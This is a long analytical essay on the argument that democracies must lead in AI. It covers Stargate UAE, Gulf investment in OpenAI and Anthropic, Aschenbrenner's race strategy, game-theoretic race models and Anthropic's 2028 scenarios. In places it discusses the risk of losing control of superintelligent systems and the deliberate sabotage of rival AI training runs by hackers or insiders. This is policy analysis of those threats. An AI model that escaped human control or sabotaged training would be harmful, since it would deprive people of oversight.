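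Access to the chips came with conditions. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. OpenAI promised, for all its foreign partnerships, to approve every person or organisation that gets access to its models and information systems. It also promised to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some models may be too dangerous for some locations. These measures address theft, including by insiders, but do much less to restrict how a host government uses access it is entitled to.

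Construction began in 2025. As of September 2026, the first 200 megawatts of the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster were due to come online before the end of the year. The whole campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts.

By then a war had disrupted the plans for the rest. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project's design. They said it would probably spread the later phases over several sites and was considering building some of them underground and adding air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

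These attacks belong in the lesser-evil calculation. The cluster stands near an air base that hosts American troops and was already a target. The project may therefore have added little danger for people living nearby, but they had no vote on whether to accept it.

The partnership has continued to grow despite the war. In early November 2026 Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. The agreements cover energy, investment and public services, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

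### Better American than Chinese?

The defence of Stargate UAE is a smaller version of Altman's original argument. The UAE was going to adopt AI with somebody's help, and if American companies had refused, Chinese ones would have gained the market and the influence that comes with it. The deal has already loosened the country's ties with China. OpenAI can also impose terms that a Chinese supplier might not. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that OpenAI will not allow its models to enable mass surveillance or persecution in any country. Democracies have also worked with dictatorships against worse ones, as they did with Stalin against Hitler.

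The strength of this defence depends on what China could have supplied. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers smuggle American chips and rent American computing power, China would have struggled to build a comparable cluster in Abu Dhabi in 2025. For at least a few years, the likelier alternative was a smaller data centre. The defence is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese chips may improve, and a government that has built its services on one supplier's systems will find it hard to switch.

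The main objection is that the UAE is not a democracy. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes its government as authoritarian by any ordinary definition, with no political parties, free press or open elections. The article cites the US State Department, which found credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people living abroad, and Freedom House, which gives the country 18 out of 100 for freedom.

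The objection is stronger because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok, and in 2020 the researcher Bill Marczak linked the app to Tahnoun and G42. G42 is OpenAI's first partner under a definition of democratic AI that includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

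OpenAI has also been working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that it would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. On the same day, OpenAI published its rules for local versions. They allow changes to language and tone but not to the substance or balance of facts, and they require ChatGPT to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. Most companies that censor content abroad have offered less. But the promises about balance and disclosure cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, and the version Albergotti describes is for government use. The ban on helping with surveillance and persecution applies everywhere,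 but enforcing it depends on OpenAI noticing violations by a customer that is also a business partner.

Altman had praised the UAE before the deal, suggesting it could serve the world as a "regulatory sandbox", a place to try out rules for AI. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, objected that democracies could not replicate the Emirati approach.

China is much larger than the UAE and has a far stronger military, but its citizens have about as little power to remove their rulers as the UAE's do. The UAE falls on the democratic side of Altman's divide because it is aligned with Washington. A defender can accept this and still have a prudential case, since the United States has good reason to prefer a friendly autocracy with American chips to one that works with Beijing. The moral case is weakened more, because Altman warned about governments that use AI to cement their power, and Emirati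 dissidents have as much to fear from that as Chinese dissidents do.

### Gulf money at Anthropic

OpenAI's competitors have the same difficulty. In July 2025 WIRED obtained an internal message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that this would enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

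The argument for taking money from authoritarian governments is itself a lesser-evil argument. The reasoning is that a safety-minded company must stay at the frontier to keep those governments from leading in AI, and that it needs their money to stay there. Amodei conceded that investors would gain some soft power over the company. The reasoning is coherent if the money buys little influence, and a small shareholding is less of a commitment than a data centre in the investor's country. But it has no obvious limit, because it could excuse any concession that helps a company keep up, and keeping up gets more expensive every year.

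Anthropic went ahead and accepted investment from MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company that Tahnoun also chairs, in its $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited, according to The Intercept. MGX also owns part of OpenAI, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that an MGX fund of nearly $50 billion was investing in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI. Abu Dhabi's government therefore has a financial interest in three American developers, at least two of which say they are keeping AI out of authoritarian hands.

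### What "democratic" could mean

"Democratic AI" may mean at least four things, and Stargate UAE fits some of them better than others.

| What has to be democratic | The test | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's home state | Do voters and independent courts have power over the company? | Yes, for OpenAI and its American partners |
| The users' government | Can the people using the system vote out their rulers? | No |
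| The way rules are made | Do the people affected have a say in how the system works? | Hardly: companies and two governments agreed the terms |
| The system's behaviour | Does it respect users' freedom and refuse to help with repression? | Partly, if OpenAI enforces its own rules |

Altman's argument for an American lead relies on the first meaning. That meaning has some substance, because Congress or an American court can stop OpenAI from doing something, while Emirati voters cannot stop G42. But it offers the least to people outside the United States, and it is only as reliable as American democracy, which Hendrix already described as faltering in 2025.

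The second meaning would rule out the UAE as a customer. It would also count a Chinese model as democratic when Brazilians use it, which is presumably not what Altman wants. The fourth meaning ignores nationality, so it would count a Chinese system as democratic if it refused to help the police track dissidents, but not an American system that helped them. Most of OpenAI's written definition fits this fourth meaning, while its sales pitch depends on the first.

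The third meaning is the closest to legitimacy, and OpenAI has done the least about it. The company says it is "excited to collaborate" on ways for people around the world to help shape AI, but doesn't specify any. Altman's example of ICANN is more promising. The US government set up ICANN in 1998, and it is now independent, with representatives from many countries. Neither OpenAI for Countries nor the Stargate UAE announcement includes a date or a condition for a similar handover.

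## Aschenbrenner and other strategists on why a lead should bring safety

Altman asked for an American lead without explaining how it would make AI itself safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered an explanation in *Situational Awareness*, his long June 2024 essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he argues that developers will need to slow down at the most dangerous moment, and that they can do so only if democracies are well ahead. People who worry about safety usually want to go slower from the start, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to go faster first. Dario Amodei's entente, which the physicist Max Tegmark has criticised, relies on a similar idea.

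### From superintelligence to military dominance

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors so quickly that AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within about a year. The first country to reach that point would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. If it set them to work on weapons, it could make decades of military progress in a few years.

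Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and so might a lead of a few months if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

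Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could probably overcome those too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a counterargument from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Nobody can test either view yet. But if Fearon is right, neither country could use a lead to dictate terms to the other. Both the fear driving the race and the hope of ending it on American terms would then be exaggerated.

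Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a society that can notice its mistakes and correct them. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot police force could permanently prevent that. This reason for preferring a democratic winner is more modest than claiming that democratic values are better.

### How a lead would pay for safety

Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to raise new technical problems about whether people can trust and control systems much cleverer than they are. To solve them, a developer might have to stop for six months at a critical point, or move a large share of its compute from improving its models to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks a country two months ahead of a feared rival would not dare do either, but a country two years ahead could. He calls this the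 ability to "cash in" parts of the lead.

He considered a treaty instead and thought it fanciful. He compared it with the arms control of the 1980s, when the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated and built some more would have gained very little. With superintelligence, a side that secretly resumed work might gain everything within months, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also find traditional arms control poorly suited to AI, though they propose other forms of agreement.

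Aschenbrenner would therefore wait to negotiate until the United States was clearly going to win. It would then offer China a deal in which it promised not to interfere in Chinese affairs and shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He says the world controlled nuclear weapons this way. That fairly describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with nuclear energy. But by 1968 the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and had helped write the treaty. The Baruch Plan, proposed before the Soviet Union had the bomb, failed. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin refused that plan because he knew he would soon have a bomb, whereas the United States would be making its offer to a rival that knew it could not catch up.

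A more basic difficulty with using a lead for safety is that a leader who believes a few months could decide who dominates the world will be very reluctant to give up six of them. A two-year lead would leave plenty of time to spare after a six-month delay, but Tarun Chhabra estimated in 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead, which would barely cover one.

Aschenbrenner did not trust private companies with superintelligence. He thought their security was so weak that China could steal their algorithms, or even a finished model that it could use for its own AI research. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American labs would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected the US government to have its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. One summary of *Situational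 Awareness* lists a sane chain of command, a coalition of democracies and a nonproliferation regime among the things the project would need. He also wanted the data centres built in the United States and "not in dictatorships that offer easy money", though OpenAI announced Stargate UAE eleven months later.

The government has not behaved as Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, points to commercial deals and looser export controls where he had predicted tighter security. Rendall and colleagues add that somebody in authority has to want to use the lead for safety. They cite the Trump administration's announced aim of "global AI dominance" and see little sign that it cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. A lead lets a government be careful, but a government that does not take the danger seriously will use it to get further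 ahead.

### What the race models show

The idea that close races are the most dangerous is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed it in a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

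A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Aschenbrenner's argument is closest to the case in which all the teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose before the runner-up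 finds it worthwhile to gamble. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

This supports Aschenbrenner, since a bigger lead does bring more safety. But halving the enmity helps just as much as doubling the lead. When the United States leads, the enmity that matters is that of the runner-up, China, meaning how much it would mind an American victory. If the United States doubled its lead in a way that also doubled China's fear of losing, it would be no safer. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would help reduce that fear if China believed it.

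In the model, if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that know each other's capabilities face an average 67 per cent chance of disaster. The chance would be 50 per cent if they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, so information adds to the danger. With capabilities known, halving the enmity lowers the two teams' risk to 42 per cent, while five teams at full enmity face a risk of 83 per cent. These percentages follow from arbitrary assumptions, so only the direction of the changes means much. The model also leaves out spying, war and negotiation, and because teams get their capabilities by luck, it cannot show whether trying to widen a lead would work.

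*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level, as Aschenbrenner would expect. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other takes the opportunity to keep racing. The leader has then used its lead to pause, but the world still faces the risk from the laggard's system. If both governments think loss of control would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does.

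### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument Aschenbrenner's premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that China's leaders would then see that a successful American project would leave them at Washington's mercy. They would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.

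Katzke and Futerman argue that that danger can be avoided in only three ways, none of which helps the case for racing. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but the data centres, power supplies and chip orders would be too large to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win, but it would think so only if the race were close, which would leave no margin for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because China could erase the lead by stealing American models, but would have more reason to attack if it could not steal them.

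Their other two dangers also follow from the assumption of decisive advantage. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army on earth would be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one. The system would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of its competitors, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If people did control it, the few officials or executives in charge would have power over Congress and the courts as well as over China, so a race meant to prevent authoritarian rule could lead to it at home.

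Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

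That result depends on the low value given to racing alone. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state would do better to race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the winner of a well-managed race could secure freedom for a century, would choose a much higher number than 2. Katzke and Futerman chose a low one because they think even a lone racer risks war, loss of control and tyranny. The disagreement is about how likely those disasters are, which game theory cannot settle.

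Aschenbrenner also considers the danger of attack. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", and one purpose of his late offer to China is to prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, give him some support here. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, especially while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner because that is when he wants the leader to slow down.

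### Sabotage short of war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, probably without starting a war. They are not hostile to American AI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told President Trump that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

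Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried government would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, attack the cooling or power supply more openly, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Protecting a project against these attacks would be very difficult. A data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. A government project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, in a desert compound visible to satellites and with many Chinese nationals among its researchers, would be an obvious target. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, rivals would stop any country from getting far enough ahead to use its lead for safety.

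They do not recommend a pause instead, arguing that voluntary moratoria would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and because nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. They want the United States to make its own advanced chips, keep its forces up to date and deter any country, presumably including itself, from trying to seize a monopoly.

This deterrence may not be reliable. A government has to notice a dangerous project in time, judge correctly how close it is to success and then disable it, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* objects that the advantage of moving first is so great that the standoff would become a race, with each side tempted to launch an unfinished system before its rival could. If deterrence does work, it weakens the lesser-evil argument, because a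 United States that could reliably stop a Chinese bid for dominance would not need to build superintelligence first to prevent one.

### Is China racing?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, challenged the premise that there was a rival to beat. In his essay *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". With Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, he argued in The Wire China that the real race was between American companies, who used the threat of China to resist regulation. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks and is usually seen as a step towards superintelligence. They found that most influential policy advisers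 in China doubted AGI was imminent, that official policy focused more on spreading AI through the economy, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that Beijing had made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's compute, which a serious state project would require. It also reports that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay came out. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and by 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if the world takes his advice, though he presumably also believes the forecasts he is investing in line with.

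The evidence about China is mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, not a government's, but private companies lead the American effort too.

Aschenbrenner's best answer is that he was predicting how China would respond to future progress, so evidence that it was not racing in 2025 does not refute him. In 2024 he already thought Chinese models were at best comparable with those of second-tier American labs, but he expected that any progress dramatic enough to alarm Washington would alarm Beijing as well. He compared China to Google in late 2022, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

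Whether Beijing has decided to race affects what the United States should do in the meantime. If it has not, a highly publicized American project is among the things most likely to persuade it to, and the period before it decides is probably the best time to seek an agreement. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race could help cause one. Wrongly assuming that China is not racing would also be harmful, since a China that was racing in secret would benefit from American restraint.

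### A worked example

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might race even at some risk to humanity's survival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, with consequences Washington regards as equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. But the example compares only two options, and much of the dispute is about whether there is a third.

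The numbers in the following example are invented. Let *A* be the harm of authoritarian dominance and *C* the harm of loss of control, and assume the two outcomes cannot both happen.

| Policy | Chance of authoritarian dominance | Chance of loss of control | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not racing | 40% | 5% | 0.40*A* + 0.05*C* |
| Racing | 20% | 10% | 0.20*A* + 0.10*C* |
| Coordination that works | 25% | 3% | 0.25*A* + 0.03*C* |
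| Coordination that works half the time | 32.5% | 4% | 0.325*A* + 0.04*C* |

Racing lowers the risk of dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the risk of losing control by 5, so it is better than not racing if *A* is greater than 0.25*C*. Even someone who thinks losing control is three times as bad as dominance should race.

The result changes if coordination works. Compared with successful coordination, racing lowers the risk of dominance by only 5 points and raises the risk of losing control by 7. Racing is then better only if *A* is greater than 1.4*C*, so authoritarian dominance would have to be considerably worse than loss of control. That is hard to believe if losing control could kill everyone, although some people might believe it of a tyranny that lasted for ever.

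Coordination might also fail. Suppose it works half the time, and the rest of the time the rival cheats while the country holds back, which leaves the country with the figures for not racing. Racing is then better if *A* is greater than 0.48*C*, which is true if the two disasters are equally bad but not if loss of control is three times as bad. To be the better choice, coordination has to work about 88 per cent of the time if the two are equally bad, but only about 53 per cent of the time if loss of control is twice as bad.

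The verdict therefore depends on whether coordination is feasible and how quickly a country would notice that it had failed. If the United States could detect cheating at once and resume racing without having lost ground, a failed attempt would do no harm, and the threshold would go back up to 1.4*C*. Aschenbrenner believes that a few months' delay in noticing could be fatal. Katzke and Futerman think that such a large project would be easy to see from outside, at least while it needs enormous data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use much less compute.

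Even the policy with the lowest expected harm may not do enough good to count as a lesser evil. The risks in the example are also far higher than earlier scientists would have tolerated. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton was prepared to accept a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent, for the same reason that some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

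### A lead in what?

Aschenbrenner measures the lead in months or years, and Armstrong and colleagues reduce it to a single number. In September 2026 Bauschard, replying to Amodei, objected that there is no single lead to measure. Different countries could lead in scientific discovery, cyber defence, robotics, autonomous weapons, manufacturing and the use of AI in ordinary institutions. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices.

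The size and length of a lead are also unclear. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, without either army being able to do anything new. Bauschard thinks a difference matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could disable American weapons by cyberattack and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, that would be a dangerous lead regardless of how the two countries' models ranked. The degree of danger would depend on whether the attack worked reliably outside a test, whether China could carry it out on a large scale, and how soon the Americans would have a defence.

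A defender can reply that superintelligence would make these distinctions unimportant, because whoever had it would soon lead in everything else. Bauschard answers that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Even if AI is less powerful than that, he warns, an overwhelming American lead might prompt Beijing to act, for example against Taiwan, before the advantage became permanent.

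The vagueness is a particular problem for the claim that a lead can be used to improve safety, because that claim involves two different leads. A developer deciding how long it can pause needs to know how soon a rival could build a system as dangerous as the one it is holding back. To impose safety rules on China afterwards, the United States would need a military advantage that China could not counter. The United States could have either lead without the other. Chhabra's estimate is relevant to the length of a pause but gives little indication of whether Beijing would have to accept the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer it.

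## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead, 2024–2026

Since October 2024, Dario Amodei and Anthropic have made and revised the case for a democratic lead in half a dozen essays and papers. Amodei first used the comparison with China as a reason for democracies to build AI quickly. By the autumn of 2026 he wanted them to slow down, and he used the same comparison to decide how far they could.

### The entente and Tegmark's reply

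In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mainly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, Amodei proposed an entente, a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. AI would give it military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

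As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same bargain as everyone else, which was to give up competing with democracies, receive the benefits and "not fight a superior foe". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

The entente offers other countries less than the Baruch Plan did. Baruch promised that the United States would eventually dispose of its bombs and hand over its knowledge, whereas the entente's coalition keeps its superior systems and shares some of what they produce. A government that joins to avoid facing a stronger army has a self-interested reason to comply, but it has not agreed that the coalition is entitled to lead.

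Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He expected China to respond to an entente by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety. He also thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and called the competition a "suicide race". If he is right, no one will be able to control the first AGI, so both sides will lose whichever of them builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

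He wanted countries to build tool AI instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Companies would have to quantify the risk of AGI convincingly before deploying it, as makers of jet engines already do for their products. For systems that might be uncontrollable, the standards would also cover development.

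Tegmark's plan requires little trust, because a government that believes AGI is uncontrollable has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building it, whatever its rival does. But the plan fails if either government thinks it can control AGI. It also gives other countries no more say than the entente does, since Tegmark expected the United States and China to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting similar standards.

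Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI, so he and Tegmark differ mainly about the odds. A commenter on Tegmark's article thought the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably favour the entente while accepting much of what Tegmark says about safety.

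Two years later, Amodei gave a fuller answer in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the size of the risks depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he thought, "we can make them very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

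### Limits on what democracies may do with AI

Amodei next argued for holding China back. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, urged the incoming administration to adopt strong export controls. After DeepSeek released its open model later that month, Amodei concluded that the controls were now "even more existentially important", according to ChinaTalk, because China had gained its first company able to compete with the three to five American ones at or near the frontier. He concluded this even though the release might have suggested that the existing controls had failed.

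This reasoning treats weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and strong ones as evidence that they need tightening, so it is hard to say what would count against the controls. Amodei could answer that controls can slow a rival without stopping it. The best support for that answer comes from Chinese executives, one of whom Anthropic quotes as saying that access to the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact.

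*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) addressed the danger that democracies might abuse the advantage themselves. Amodei wrote that they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. He was less categorical about fully autonomous weapons, which democracies might need against foreign armies, but wanted strong safeguards on them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, as ranking such companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. They own the data centres, know the models best and in some cases can influence hundreds of millions of users.

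In June, Amodei proposed laws based on these limits in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an "off switch" controlled by judges or a legal review panel. The government could not use such weapons against Americans. It could no longer buy personal data in bulk and analyse it for domestic surveillance. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have the right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government was using against them.

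These limits matter to the lesser-evil argument because it compares how two governments would use the same power. If the United States used AI to watch and control its own citizens, the difference between an American lead and a Chinese one would shrink, and preventing a Chinese lead would justify less harm to others. But the limits were only proposals, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over similar restrictions.

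The June essay also revised the terms of the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend each other against attack. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones Amodei wanted at home. The 2024 version had asked countries to support the coalition's strategy. Under the new terms, the UAE, one of Anthropic's investors, would have to change considerably before it could join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join. But he still wanted staying outside to become "less and less attractive", so a country that declined could expect pressure.

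### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, its most detailed version of the argument. The company expects AI to have transformed economies and militaries by 2028, and the paper describes two ways the competition with China could stand by then. In the paper, the outcome depends on whether Washington adopts three policies: closing the loopholes in its chip controls, stopping distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. All three would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

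| | If Washington acts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chinese access to American chips | Enforcement blocks most smuggling and offshore rental | Both continue, and Washington loosens its controls |
| World market | American AI runs the global economy, and Chinese companies sell to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
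| Security | American superiority deters aggression | Chinese hackers get into more infrastructure in the US and most other countries |
| Cooperation on safety | The US has leverage to bring Beijing in | Competitive pressure makes safety measures less likely |

The United States leads in both scenarios, so the choice is between a large American lead and a small one. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies might overtake American ones, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario they are still a few months behind, roughly where Anthropic placed them in May 2026. Much of the paper's evidence concerns how bad it would be if the Chinese Communist Party led, and that evidence supports the proposed policies only if a small lead is likely to disappear or is dangerous in itself.

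Anthropic gives reasons to think a small lead is dangerous. China might make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Like Aschenbrenner, the company expects a close race to discourage caution, and adds that governments might put off regulation for fear of falling behind. But these dangers are smaller than the danger of authoritarian control of the most powerful AI.

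### How large is the lead?

The United States has a large lead over China in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

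American models are not as far ahead as the US advantage in compute alone would suggest. Anthropic attributes the difference to smuggling, offshore rental and distillation. There is evidence of all three. In one smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

More recent figures do not show that the lead has grown. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. He calculated that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. Earlier in the year, Tarun Chhabra had put the American lead at six to nine months. The two estimates use different methods, so they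 do not prove that the lead has halved. Raschka's relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of models trained on a rival's outputs, and it leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

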